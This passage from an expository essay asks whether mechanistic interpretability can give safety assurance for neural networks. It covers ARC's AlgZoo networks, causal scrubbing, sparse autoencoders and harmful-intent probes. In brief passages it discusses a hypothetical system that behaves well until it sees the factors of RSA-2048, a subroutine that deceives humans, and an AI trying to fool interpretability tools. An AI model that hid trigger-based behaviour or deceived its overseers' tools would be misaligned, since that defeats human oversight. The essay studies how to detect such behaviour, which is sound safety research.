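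But justification also depends on what problem people intended the system to solve, which nobody can learn by studying a network. Suppose someone finds the XOR network without any documentation and analyses it completely. They will learn that it computes XOR, but not whether its owner wanted OR, which would make the network faulty.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use three levels of analysis that the vision scientist David Marr set out in 1982, which help locate the gap. The lowest level is the physical implementation, which for a neural network is matrix multiplication on computer chips, and people already understand it almost completely. The middle level is the algorithm, which most interpretability research tries to recover. The top level is the goal of the computation and why that goal is appropriate. Researchers might be able to infer a network's goal from its algorithm, but whether the goal is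 appropriate depends on what people want from the network.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on formal explanations of neural networks, lists "something to align to" as a separate requirement of its approach. This is a mathematically defined function, possibly too slow to use in practice, that scores a model's outputs or the resulting states of the world. A complete explanation of the model would not provide this function.

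A partial specification is enough for some purposes. The researchers who discovered that image models were using fishermen's fingers to identify fish could see that this was a mistake without a formal definition of a fish. Filan similarly hoped that developers could detect any "deceive the human" subroutine in a network. A list of unwanted mechanisms is easier to write than a definition of good behaviour, but it only protects against problems its writers anticipated.

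HRAD would not have provided the goal either, but it was meant to provide a standard for good reasoning. If researchers found that a network always defects when it plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, interpretability would show them how the network makes that choice. They would need a theory of decisions to know whether the choice was an error.

### Situations nobody foresaw

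Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness over a particular set of inputs, and Gao's tests also need inputs to run on. Coverage concerns unforeseen situations, which may lie outside any such set.

Filan gave the example of a system that could in principle behave well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that cryptographers use as a challenge, and then act differently. Nobody has found these factors, so developers cannot show them to the system in training or testing, but it may come across them years later. Developers could find such a rule only by looking inside the network.

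To cover untested inputs, an explanation has to include the conditions under which each mechanism works. The AND unit, for example, needs inputs no greater than 1. In a large network, researchers would also have to show that no unexplained part becomes active under the new conditions. If a circuit accounts for 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour, the remaining 20 per cent may be harmless noise, or it may matter in an unusual case.

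A mathematician who read Gao's post raised another possibility, that researchers might divide all the relevant inputs into small regions and find a good explanation for each region, but no explanation that holds across all of them. It is unclear how much assurance this would give. Developers could rely on each explanation within its own region, but they would have to know which region an input belonged to, and an unforeseen input might not belong to any.

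### Before deployment and after

HRAD was supposed to produce its theoretical insights before anyone built the machine. Interpretability researchers need a trained network to work on, so they have only the time between its training and when it could do serious harm. Olah saw interpretability as a second chance because developers could inspect a network before releasing it and, if it had learned something dangerous, throw it away and train another. He also wanted them to keep checking as they built more capable systems. Hubinger added the condition that the AI must not be actively trying to deceive the tools.

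Filan wanted developers to complete the check before a system controls anything that could cause a catastrophe, such as an internet connection or even a screen that a person is watching. He regarded methods that run the network, which include ablation and much other current practice, as suspect unless the network's outputs are safely contained. Shah asked when the check would have to happen if a system met the real world gradually. OpenAI Five, a system that played a video game, faced increasingly capable human players during its training, before OpenAI let the public play against it online. Filan replied that he had set this problem aside and hoped somebody else would solve it. If a system already acts on the world while it trains, the analysis would have to begin during training.

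Assurance that lasts as the network changes is harder still to provide. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda told the podcast AXRP (2023) that he saw the core of the field as whether people can "take a single model checkpoint and understand it". A checkpoint is a copy of the network's weights at one point in training. Further training changes the weights, and researchers then have to find out which parts of their explanation still hold. HRAD's work on Vingean reflection was meant to provide an argument that covered a machine's successors in advance.

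To reduce the labour, Olah's team was working on a method it called model diffing, in which researchers would systematically compare two versions of a network and describe the differences in terms of concepts, not individual weights. If this worked, they could concentrate on what had changed. Nanda has also found that understanding a finished network can explain how it developed. He said that once he had worked out what a small network did at the end of training, what had happened during training "just fell out".

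Steven Byrnes, commenting on Hubinger's post, distinguished understanding one trained model from understanding why a particular architecture and training method work well. Persistence requires something slightly different from either, a reason to expect that further training will preserve a safe mechanism. Gao comes closer to providing one when he argues that the better developers understand why a safety method works, the more likely it is to keep working in future systems, or at least to give warning before it fails. This is a good reason to want understanding, but a warning gives less assurance than knowing in advance that the next system will be safe.

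### What to look for inside a network

Researchers who examine a network's internals need some idea of what to look for. In *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment* (2020), Filan proposed that this should come from a theory of what agents should look like and which facts about their structure could lead them to behave badly. Although he had no plan for building an aligned AI, he wanted developers to combine this theory with mechanistic transparency, so that they could understand the systems they built well enough to tell whether a system could cause human extinction and whether it might try.

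The theory would have to define terms such as "agent", "belief" and "preference" using facts that developers can find in a system before they run it. Filan rejected defining an agent as anything that an observer can best predict by assuming it pursues some objective. That definition depends on who the observer is, and it requires watching the system act, by which time it may be dangerous. He compared the definitions needed to that of temperature, which physicists can define abstractly but can also measure with a thermometer. He expected theorists to tell interpretability researchers which problems to look for, and to learn from what they found.

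Shah objected that understanding the agents that training produces requires a theory of arbitrary agents, not ideal ones. He thought John Wentworth's work on how agents and abstractions arise in natural systems was much more relevant than MIRI's, although he allowed that MIRI's kind of theory might help people discover what could go wrong. AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022) shows how incomplete such a theory was. Wentworth observed that biologists describe the bacterium E. coli as gathering information, keeping a model of its surroundings and making decisions. But their actual models of it are simple equations with some feedback loops, and they cannot derive the bacterium's goals or its model of the world from those equations. Interpretability researchers have the same difficulty with a far more complicated system.

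Filan conceded that a theory of ideal agents alone would not be enough, but he thought a theory of very good agents would be, because developers could discard any system that was not a very good agent. He said this depends on whether machine learning produces good enough agents. Developers would also have to discard useful, profitable systems that the theory did not cover, which is a lot to expect. Shah's objection is therefore stronger for the systems that companies actually train. A theory of ideal agents is still useful once researchers have worked out how a system reasons, because they can compare its reasoning with the theory.

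One forum commenter argued that researchers cannot get the right concepts just by studying networks, and that it would be very hard to discover first-order logic by examining a mathematician's brain if nobody had already invented it. The network that learned modular addition supports the point. Researchers could recognise a Fourier transform in its weights because mathematicians had worked out what one was long before. Theorists of agency do not yet have concepts that settled. *Why Agent Foundations?* lists some of their open questions, including what it means for part of the world to optimise something and how an agent can model a world bigger than itself. Until theorists have better answers, interpretability researchers may see a network's goals without recognising them.

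## Has any trained network been fully explained?

A complete explanation should be easiest to find for a small network that does something people already understand, because researchers have the right concepts and can inspect every weight. Even so, they have not got very far. ARC considers one network with 10 parameters fully explained and one with 32 more or less explained. It has put substantial effort into a network with 432 parameters and still does not understand it.

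### From weights to an algorithm

In a small network, researchers can usually begin by reading the weights and looking for a pattern that suggests an algorithm. The standard example is a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition. Neel Nanda and colleagues published an explanation of it in 2023. The network added two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and gave the remainder after dividing the sum by 113.

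They found that the weights that encode each number varied in regular waves, and that only a handful of frequencies mattered. This suggested the algorithm. The network places each number at an angle on a circle, much as a clock face does with the hours, and stores the sine and cosine of the angle. If a has the angle wa and b has the angle wb, the network can find the angle of their sum with an identity from school trigonometry, together with a similar one for the sine:

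cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

Each possible answer c then gets a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. The frequency w is a multiple of 2π/113, so adding 113 leads back to the same angle and the network needs no separate step for wrapping. A single frequency would separate the answers poorly. At the lowest frequency, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. Adding the scores from several frequencies widens the gap, because a wrong answer that scores close to 1 at one frequency usually scores much lower at another.

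Nanda and colleagues tested this by ablation. The network failed when they removed the few important frequencies, but removing everything else did no harm.

Their explanation is missing a step. The algorithm multiplies waves together, but the network's units can only add up their inputs and output zero if the sum is negative. The researchers showed that the units' outputs closely fit the products the algorithm needs, but did not work out from the weights how the units produce them or how large the errors could be. The network has only 12,769 possible inputs, so anyone can confirm its accuracy by testing them all, but the researchers could not have worked out the accuracy from the explanation alone.

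The explanation may also not apply to another network that does the same job. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues found that small changes to the training set-up, such as different starting weights, could lead a network to learn a qualitatively different algorithm from the same examples. One alternative uses the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the sum.

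Sometimes a network has not learned the intended rule. In 2023 Stephen Casper published a small transformer trained on labels from a secret function, and challenged others to find the function and the network's mechanism. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, found the mechanism but not the function. They argued that nobody could feasibly recover the function from the network because the network had never learned it. Casper accepted this and marked the challenge as solved, with an asterisk, according to *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*. The case supports the point that a specification has to come from outside the network.

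### One behaviour in a language model

Kevin Wang and colleagues applied similar methods to a real language model in 2022. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with more than 100 million parameters, completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave the bag to", where the right continuation is "Anna".

The researchers traced the model's preference for the name that isn't repeated to 26 of its 144 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Some heads detect that "Tom" occurs twice. Others pass on a signal that steers the final heads away from the repeated name, and the final heads copy the remaining one. To check the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences, and the model kept most of its preference for the right name. They also found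 backup heads that took over the copying when the usual ones were disabled.

The circuit covers a single behaviour, and the researchers tested it on sentences they generated from templates. They also left out the layers of ordinary units that alternate with the attention heads, and kept those layers intact during the tests. An explanation of the whole model would have to cover those layers and all the model's other behaviours.

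Explanations of networks somewhat larger than the modular addition one are generally less complete. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. When the network has several possible moves for a box, it subtracts the strength of each option from all the others, so that only the strongest remains. Slightly different weights for each direction break ties, for instance in favour of down over right. The researchers believed their account combined completeness and complexity better than earlier work, but they still described it as partial.

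### Causal scrubbing and its limits

In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed causal scrubbing, the test that Gao favours. The tester swaps activations between inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right, and replaces the activations of any part that should be irrelevant with that part's activations on randomly chosen inputs. The tester makes all these swaps at once and measures how much the network's performance drops.

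Suppose someone claims that the AND unit in the XOR network detects whether the first input is true. If so, the unit should give the same output for "true, false" and "true, true". A tester runs the network on "true, false" but replaces the AND unit's output with its output from "true, true", which is 1. The OR unit also outputs 1, so the two cancel and the network answers "false". The right answer is "true", so the claim is wrong.

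Causal scrubbing is better at exposing bad explanations than at recognising complete ones. It swaps activations between inputs that an explanation treats as equivalent. If an explanation treats no two inputs as equivalent, nothing can be swapped, so it passes perfectly while explaining nothing, as a copy of the weights would. A test of full understanding therefore also has to measure the explanation's size.

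### Explanation as prediction

ARC proposed a test of this kind and applied it to some very small networks in *AlgZoo*, a collection it published in January 2026. AlgZoo's networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and are trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC thought that researchers aiming at full understanding had spent too much effort on partly understanding enormous models and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones.

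Because training optimises a network for a particular loss, ARC defines explaining the network as producing a mechanistic estimate of that loss, which means predicting it by deduction from the network's structure. In practice, ARC mostly estimates accuracy, which is closely related. The usual alternative is sampling, where researchers run the network on many random inputs, count the right answers and assume that other inputs will give similar results. ARC rules out that assumption for the network's internal parts too. If two neurons are active together on a hundred examples, the researcher has to deduce from the weights whether they usually are.

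A mechanistic estimate can be crude. If a network chooses between ten positions, someone who has not looked at its weights might estimate its accuracy at 10 per cent. This counts as mechanistic, but it explains nothing about a network that is right 95 per cent of the time. ARC has tried for several years to find better estimates. In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, for example, Wu (2024) sought one for a network that outputs the largest of several numbers.

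One way ARC judges these estimates is to compare their average squared error with that of sampling when both use the same amount of computation. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling, given suitable advice about the network.

The other is surprise accounting, which ARC uses to define full understanding. A coincidence with a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ carries n bits of surprise, so correctly calling one toss of a fair coin carries one bit. Suppose that a network chooses between two answers and gets 1,000 random questions right. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as correctly calling 1,000 coin tosses, so it carries 1,000 bits. An explanation should replace this with a smaller number of coincidences among the weights. The total surprise is the surprise of everything one had to check to produce the explanation, plus whatever remains surprising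 about the accuracy given the explanation.

ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. Picking the best of 1,024 random networks makes a coincidence of about ten bits expected, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. Training is far more selective, so it can account for larger coincidences. Any surprise beyond that amount means that the explanation has missed something.

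### The ten-parameter network

The smallest network that ARC discusses in detail reads two numbers and reports the position of the second-largest, which is simply the smaller one. It is a recurrent network, meaning that it reads its input one number at a time and applies the same weights at every step:

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W hₜ + u xₜ)

Here xₜ is the current input number, and h holds the outputs of two units, which start at zero. ReLU leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The network has ten parameters. Two are input weights in u, and four are recurrent weights in W, which feed the units' previous outputs into the next step. The remaining four are output weights, which turn h into a score for each position after the second number. The network's answer is the position with the higher score.

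ARC also wrote a version by hand that is always right and whose arithmetic is easier to follow. Call the two numbers x₀ and x₁, and the two units p and q. After the first number, p holds ReLU(x₀) and q holds ReLU(−x₀). If x₀ is 3, p is 3 and q is 0. If x₀ is −3, p is 0 and q is 3. Either way, p − q equals x₀, so the network has stored the number. After the second number, p holds ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and q holds ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The first position's score is the new p minus the new q, which is x₁ − x₀, and the second position's score is x₀ − x₁. If the numbers are 3 and 5, the scores are 2 and −2, and the network correctly picks the first position.

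The trained network does nearly the same thing as the handmade one, with less tidy weights. To compare them, ARC first rescaled the trained network in a way that doesn't change the function it computes. For example, halving all the weights into a unit and doubling all the weights out of it leaves the function the same. The unit's weight on itself is in both groups, so it doesn't change. After rescaling, the input weights are +1 and −1, and every other weight has the same sign as in the handmade version. The recurrent weights that are −1 in the handmade version lie between −1 and 0 in the trained network, and those that are +1 there are 1 or more in the trained network.

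The next step concerns the difference between the two scores, Δ, which is the second position's score minus the first's. It should be negative when x₁ is larger and positive when x₀ is larger. As long as no unit switches between passing on its sum and outputting zero, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds. Δ is then a linear function of the inputs:

Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

ARC proved from the signs and sizes of the weights that a₀ and a₁ are always positive. The values of a₀ and a₁ change when a unit switches, so Δ consists of six linear pieces. The network adds no constants to its sums, so doubling both inputs doubles every sum without switching any unit. On a graph of x₀ against x₁, the boundaries between the pieces are therefore straight lines running outwards from the origin.

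Four of the pieces lie entirely on one side of the line where x₀ equals x₁. In these, Δ has the right sign if the correct coefficient is the larger one. For example, if both numbers are positive, x₁ is larger than x₀, and a₁ is larger than a₀, then a₁x₁ must exceed a₀x₀, so Δ is negative, as it should be. ARC checked that the correct coefficient is larger in all four.

In the other two pieces, which contain the diagonal, the coefficients have to be almost equal for the network to tell close numbers apart. They are equal to within about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048, so the network changes its answer along a line tilted very slightly away from the diagonal and is wrong only for inputs between the two lines. This difference in slope produces an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian at each end of the diagonal, for a total of 1/2,048 of a radian out of 2π for the full circle. ARC draws the inputs from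 a normal distribution centred on zero, in which every direction is equally likely, so the error rate is about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or roughly 1 in 13,000. ARC measured a very close rate by running the network.

ARC needed only a handful of operations to get this figure, whereas sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. The surprise comes to about 40 bits:

| Step in the explanation | Surprise in bits |
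|---|---|
| Rescale the network, which changes nothing that it computes | 0 |
| Check the signs of all ten parameters | 10 |
| Check whether each of the four recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1, ignoring its sign | 4 |
| Deduce the form of the six pieces | 0 |
| Check which coefficient is larger in four of the pieces | 4 |
| Check that the coefficients agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ in the other two | 22 |
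| Surprise left in the accuracy after all this | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

Most of the total comes from the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each. ARC thinks it plausible that training put about 40 bits of optimisation into the network, since it probably had to tune those coefficients to be almost equal, but ARC did not measure this. The explanation is convincing even without that estimate, because it shows that the network can fail only when the two numbers have the same sign and differ by less than about 1 part in 2,000. Someone who wanted to use the network on very similar numbers would know in advance not to trust it, even if its error rate on ordinary inputs looked excellent. Neither the modular addition explanation nor the name circuit provides a warning this exact.

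### Why checking every piece stops working

ARC describes its method for the ten-parameter network as "pretty 'brute force'", because it examined the linear pieces almost one at a time. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the network's depth, and in a recurrent network each input number adds a layer. The ten-parameter network has two units and takes two steps, which makes four on-or-off choices and at most 16 combinations, of which six occur. The 432-parameter network has 16 units and takes ten steps, which makes 160 choices and up to 2¹⁶⁰ (about 10⁴⁸) combinations. Many of these can never occur, but nobody could check the rest individually.

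Under ARC's definition, an explanation cannot contain more surprise than the optimisation that went into the network, which cannot exceed the number of bits in its weights. At 32 bits per weight, the limit for the 432-parameter network is 13,824 bits. An explanation that uses even one bit for each of a million pieces would far exceed this limit and amount to a very long list of separate coincidences. It would also take much more computation than sampling.

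ARC already had to reduce the amount of calculation for the next network, which has four units and 32 parameters and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5 per cent accuracy. ARC looked for approximate symmetries, which let one calculation replace several. The handmade ten-parameter network has an exact symmetry of this kind. Reversing the signs of both inputs swaps the roles of the two units and changes the sign of the scores, so an analysis of the cases where x₀ is positive also covers those where it is negative. A trained network has such symmetries only approximately, so relying on them introduces some error.

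ARC estimated the 32-parameter network's accuracy in two ways, which exploit different symmetries and use different amounts of computation. The estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands this network, but says this is less clear than for the smaller one. It understood the network well enough to write an improved version by hand that is right 99.99 per cent of the time.

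### The 432-parameter network

The next network that ARC studied closely reads ten numbers and has an accuracy of 95.3 per cent. ARC could no longer work through the pieces, so it looked for features, as researchers do in larger models. After rescaling, it noticed that two of the 16 units, neurons 2 and 4, receive almost no input from the others and have weights close to whole numbers. At each step, neuron 2 is set to the sum of the two units' previous values. Neuron 4 is set to the new number minus that sum, or to zero if the result is negative.

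Suppose the first four numbers are 3, 7, 5 and 9:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 9 | 7 | 2 | 9 |

Neuron 2 holds the maximum before the latest number, and neuron 4 holds how much the latest number raised it, so their sum is the largest number so far. If every number so far is negative, both stay at zero.

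Three more units build on these. Neuron 7 holds the gap between the running maximum and the latest number. Neurons 6 and 1 hold similar gaps, but neuron 6's maximum leaves out the second most recent number and neuron 1's leaves out the third most recent. ARC calls these leave-one-out maxima. They help find the second-largest number because the maximum drops to that number when the largest is left out, and stays the same when any other number is left out. In the list above, the maximum without the 9 is 7.

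ARC extended the idea and wrote by hand a network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima. It is right 99 per cent of the time, more often than the trained network. But ARC does not regard the trained network as explained, for three reasons.

- Five of the 16 units have few strong connections, which is what made them readable. Most of the other 11 are much more densely connected.
- The handmade network has 22 units, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's units to any of them. The handmade network shows one way to do the task, and the trained network may do it differently.
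- The descriptions of the five units are approximate. ARC has not worked out how large the errors are, and they matter more for the units that perform more complex calculations.

As a result, ARC cannot turn what it knows into a good estimate of the network's accuracy. Predicting the figure of 95.3 per cent requires explaining the 4.7 per cent of cases that the network gets wrong, which an account of how it finds the right answer does not do. Many of these mistakes could come from the approximation errors, which ARC has not dealt with.

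ARC challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic method that estimates this network's accuracy as well as sampling does for the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat because one run of the network takes only about 2,900 multiplications. A computer can do 10,000 runs in well under a second, which would typically give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. Because a method could produce the figure of 95.3 per cent by luck, ARC suggests adding enough random noise to the weights to change the accuracy significantly, and measuring the method's average error over many such altered networks. It has also released five more networks of the same design, on which a good method should work too.

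ARC argues that understanding AlgZoo's networks is "practically a prerequisite" for fully understanding a language model, because a language model can easily do the same tasks. This does not strictly follow. The trained network has 16 units, while ARC's own design for the same task has 22, so the trained network's units may each need to play several roles. A larger network, or one trained to have few connections, might do the task in a way that is easier to understand. But nobody has shown that trained language models are easier to explain completely than small networks, and the name circuit suggests the opposite.

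### Attempts on the challenge

Two people posted partial analyses of the 432-parameter network in the discussion under *AlgZoo*. One commenter found a simple formula that predicts the values of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. It combines the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. The formula accounts for 99.2 per cent of the variation in these neurons, but nearer 95 per cent for some subsets of the data. The commenter only partly explained how the network's weights produce this behaviour, had not examined ten of the other neurons, and did not know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

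Martin Keane found that ablating almost any neuron badly damages the accuracy, so nearly the whole network takes part in the task. He also found that accuracy rises to 100 per cent when every input except the two largest is replaced with zero, which let him study a much simpler case. On his account, the network's state moves along a spiral as it reads the list, and its position on the spiral encodes which place in the list to report. A correction about a quarter of the size indicates whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest.

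Another participant asked whether Keane could turn this into an estimate of the accuracy, and pointed out that he would have to deduce the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then worked out which units are switched on at each step, and found that the pattern is quite stable once a large number has arrived. If the pattern is known, the steps that follow are linear, so he could combine them into one. He did this separately for every pair of positions the two largest numbers can occupy. He was not sure he had done what the challenge asked.

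He had not produced the estimate. In addition, his method concerns the simplified inputs, on which the network makes no mistakes. To explain the errors on ordinary inputs, he would need to show how the other eight numbers interfere. The analysis is still an advance on ARC's five units because it describes how the whole network encodes its answer.

No solution to the challenge is publicly known as of October 2026. ARC has concentrated on a different problem, untrained networks with random weights. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates of such networks' average output that are more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation, provided the layers are wide enough. The method follows an approximate probability distribution through the layers and never runs the network on an input. It depends on the weights being random, because training can make important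 some rare and complicated patterns that the method does not track. ARC's *Competing with sampling* also describes progress on trained networks with two layers.

ARC hopes to start with an estimate for a random network and update it at each step of training. In 2026 it launched a public contest, the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, to improve its methods for random networks. In its announcement, ARC still described good estimates for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models". One of its researchers wrote that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding the structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate. He thought that good small examples would be a huge win, and that continued failure to find any would be "a huge red flag".

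## How much of a large language model can be explained?

ARC could not fully explain a network with 432 parameters, and large language models have billions. Researchers therefore try to explain part of what a language model does and measure how large that part is. They often replace a component of the model with a more readable stand-in and see how much worse the model performs. To build the stand-in, they first need better units of analysis than individual neurons.

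### More features than neurons

Superposition is the proposed reason single neurons respond to unrelated things. A model with more features than neurons represents each feature with its own combination of activations.

Suppose a model has only two activations in which to record whether a text concerns sport, cooking or law. It could use these combinations:

| Topic | First activation | Second activation |
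|---|---|---|
| Sport | 1 | 0 |
| Cooking | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Law | −0.5 | −0.87 |

On a graph, these combinations point in directions 120 degrees apart. A later layer measures how strongly a text concerns a topic by multiplying each of the two activations by the topic's corresponding number, adding the results and replacing a negative total with zero. A text about sport alone produces the activations 1 and 0. The totals are 1 for sport and −0.5 for each of the other topics, so the layer detects only sport.

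A text about both sport and cooking produces the sum of their combinations, 0.5 and 0.87. The totals are 0.5 for sport, 0.5 for cooking and −1 for law, which gives the right topics at half their strength. If a text is about all three topics, the combinations cancel out and the model records nothing. Superposition therefore works only for features that rarely occur together. If each topic appears independently in one text in a hundred, only about 1 per cent of the texts about any of the topics are about more than one.

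Neither activation stands for a topic. The first is positive for sport and negative for cooking and law, so the neuron would have no clear meaning to someone who studied it alone. Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads also respond to several unrelated things, so switching to larger components does not avoid the problem.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that researchers train on a model's activations to find these combinations. It has an encoder, which turns activations into feature strengths, and a decoder, which turns feature strengths back into activations:

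f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x′ = Df + c

Here x is the list of activations at one place in the model, and x′ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The list f holds one strength for each feature and is usually much longer than x. E and D are the autoencoder's weights, and b and c are constants that it also learns. Each column of D is one feature's combination of activations, like a row of the table above. Training lowers this loss:

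L = ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term adds up the squared differences between the activations and their reconstruction. The second adds up the feature strengths, and researchers choose λ to set how much that sum matters.

The example with three topics shows why the loss includes the second term. An autoencoder that has learned the three combinations can reconstruct the activations 1 and 0 perfectly with a strength of 1 for sport. Strengths of 2 for sport, 1 for cooking and 1 for law would work equally well, because cooking and law together contribute −1 and 0. The second description is misleading, and it adds 4λ to the loss, while the first adds only λ. The penalty therefore pushes the autoencoder towards "sparse" descriptions, meaning ones with few active features. But it also makes reconstructions worse, because the autoencoder can lower its loss by leaving out a weak feature.

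Researchers label features after training rather than choosing them in advance. They base each label on the texts where the feature is most active, often with a language model's help. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) includes the labels "mentions of living rooms" and "objects and materials related to scientific experiments" for two features from Google's open model Gemma 2 9B.

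The labels that researchers give to a model's features are often only roughly right. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) describe a feature that they grouped with others for Michael Jordan, although it responds more strongly to the word "synergy". They could check their labels thoroughly for two-digit addition, because they could run the model on all 10,000 sums, and they found numerous mistakes. For example, they had labelled one feature as being for any sum ending in 5, when it was for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They expected labels to be worse in areas such as a model's refusals, where nobody can list every case.

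Features can also be narrower than the concepts people care about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, completes with the word "during". No feature was active on all twelve, so the method found no single feature for saying "during". A specific feature can also take over cases from a general one, leaving the general feature to represent something like "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles".

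### What a reconstruction loses

Researchers test an autoencoder by giving the model's later layers the reconstruction x′ in place of the real activations x. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), researchers ran this test on OpenAI's GPT-4 with an autoencoder that had 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute, the computing power used in the main phase of training.

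Earlier studies used a measure that made reconstructions look better. They compared the loss with the reconstruction in place to the loss when every activation was set to zero, which ruins a model. Suppose a model's loss is normally 2, rises to 2.5 with the reconstruction and reaches 12 with zeros. By this measure the reconstruction recovers 95 per cent of the difference between 12 and 2, even though a rise from 2 to 2.5 could separate a current model from a much weaker one.

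The autoencoder replaced the activations at only one point in GPT-4 and left the rest of the network alone, so the 10 per cent figure does not mean that it explained a tenth of the model. Even so, much of what GPT-4 had gained from the last 90 per cent of its training compute depended on information that the autoencoder's 16 million features did not capture.

### Different features from the same model

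If a sparse autoencoder found the features that a model really uses, training it twice should give the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed, which sets an autoencoder's starting weights. When they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared between seeds. They saw the same effect in three language models. Agreement depended on the autoencoder's design, and seeds shared fewer features with a then state-of-the-art design than with an older one. Paulo and Belrose concluded that researchers should treat the features as a useful way of dividing up a model's activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

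Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the disagreement matters less than that figure suggests. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained autoencoder. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict text. The unstable ones had little effect individually, and most responded to rare details of wording.

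They also found that groups of unstable features often describe the same thing in different ways. Two people might give directions across a town using different axes, one using north and east and the other north-east and south-east. None of their axes match, but both can describe every location. Autoencoders can likewise find the same small region of activations and divide it up differently. Studying the region may therefore reveal more about what a model represents than studying any one feature in it. But both results make it unsafe to conclude that a model lacks a representation just because an autoencoder has no feature for it.

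### Comparisons with simple probes

Researchers can also judge features by whether they help with a practical task, usually by comparing them with a linear probe. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations, with weights trained on labelled examples. A probe for harmful requests gives a high total when the activations resemble those of the harmful examples. It does not explain how the model arrives at those activations.

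Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether probes built from an autoencoder's features improve on standard methods. They used 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page, and made the tasks harder by using few examples, unbalanced examples, wrong labels or test data that differed from the training data. Because the best of many probes might win by luck, they picked a method for each task using validation data and only then measured it on test data. They compared the results with and without autoencoder probes among the options. In ordinary conditions, this procedure chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including these probes made the overall results slightly worse. They gave no consistent gain in the harder conditions either. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising early results disappeared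 whenever the researchers looked hard for a strong alternative method.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests that used jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to make a model ignore its safety training. They trained the probes on about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets with different jailbreaks. Some of the examples only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question.

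- Linear probes on the ordinary activations were nearly perfect, even on the new data.
- A probe that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples.
- Probes that used about 20 features worked on examples like those in training but were distinctly worse on the new data.
- Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions. These probes did significantly worse on the new data than probes trained on the real activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost information about harmful intent. The team considered other explanations, including that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent for an autoencoder to find. The team later made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

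The comparison is somewhat unfair to autoencoders as tools for explanation. Training a probe requires knowing what to look for and having labelled examples of it, whereas an autoencoder can reveal things nobody was looking for. Smith and colleagues noticed through autoencoder features that their harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and corrected this before training the probes. Kantamneni and colleagues, however, found that simpler methods could also detect problems of this kind. The loss of information is the more serious finding for anyone who wants assurance, because harmful intent is the kind of thing a safety researcher would hope to find in the features.

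### From features to steps

A list of active features does not show how a model gets from one feature to the next, so researchers use transcoders to trace the steps. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs the activations it receives, a transcoder predicts a layer's output from that layer's input, so it can take the layer's place. Transcoders replace the layers of ordinary units (MLP layers) and leave the layers of attention heads unchanged.

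Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and of every later one. For the third layer, for example, the predicted output is

y′₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

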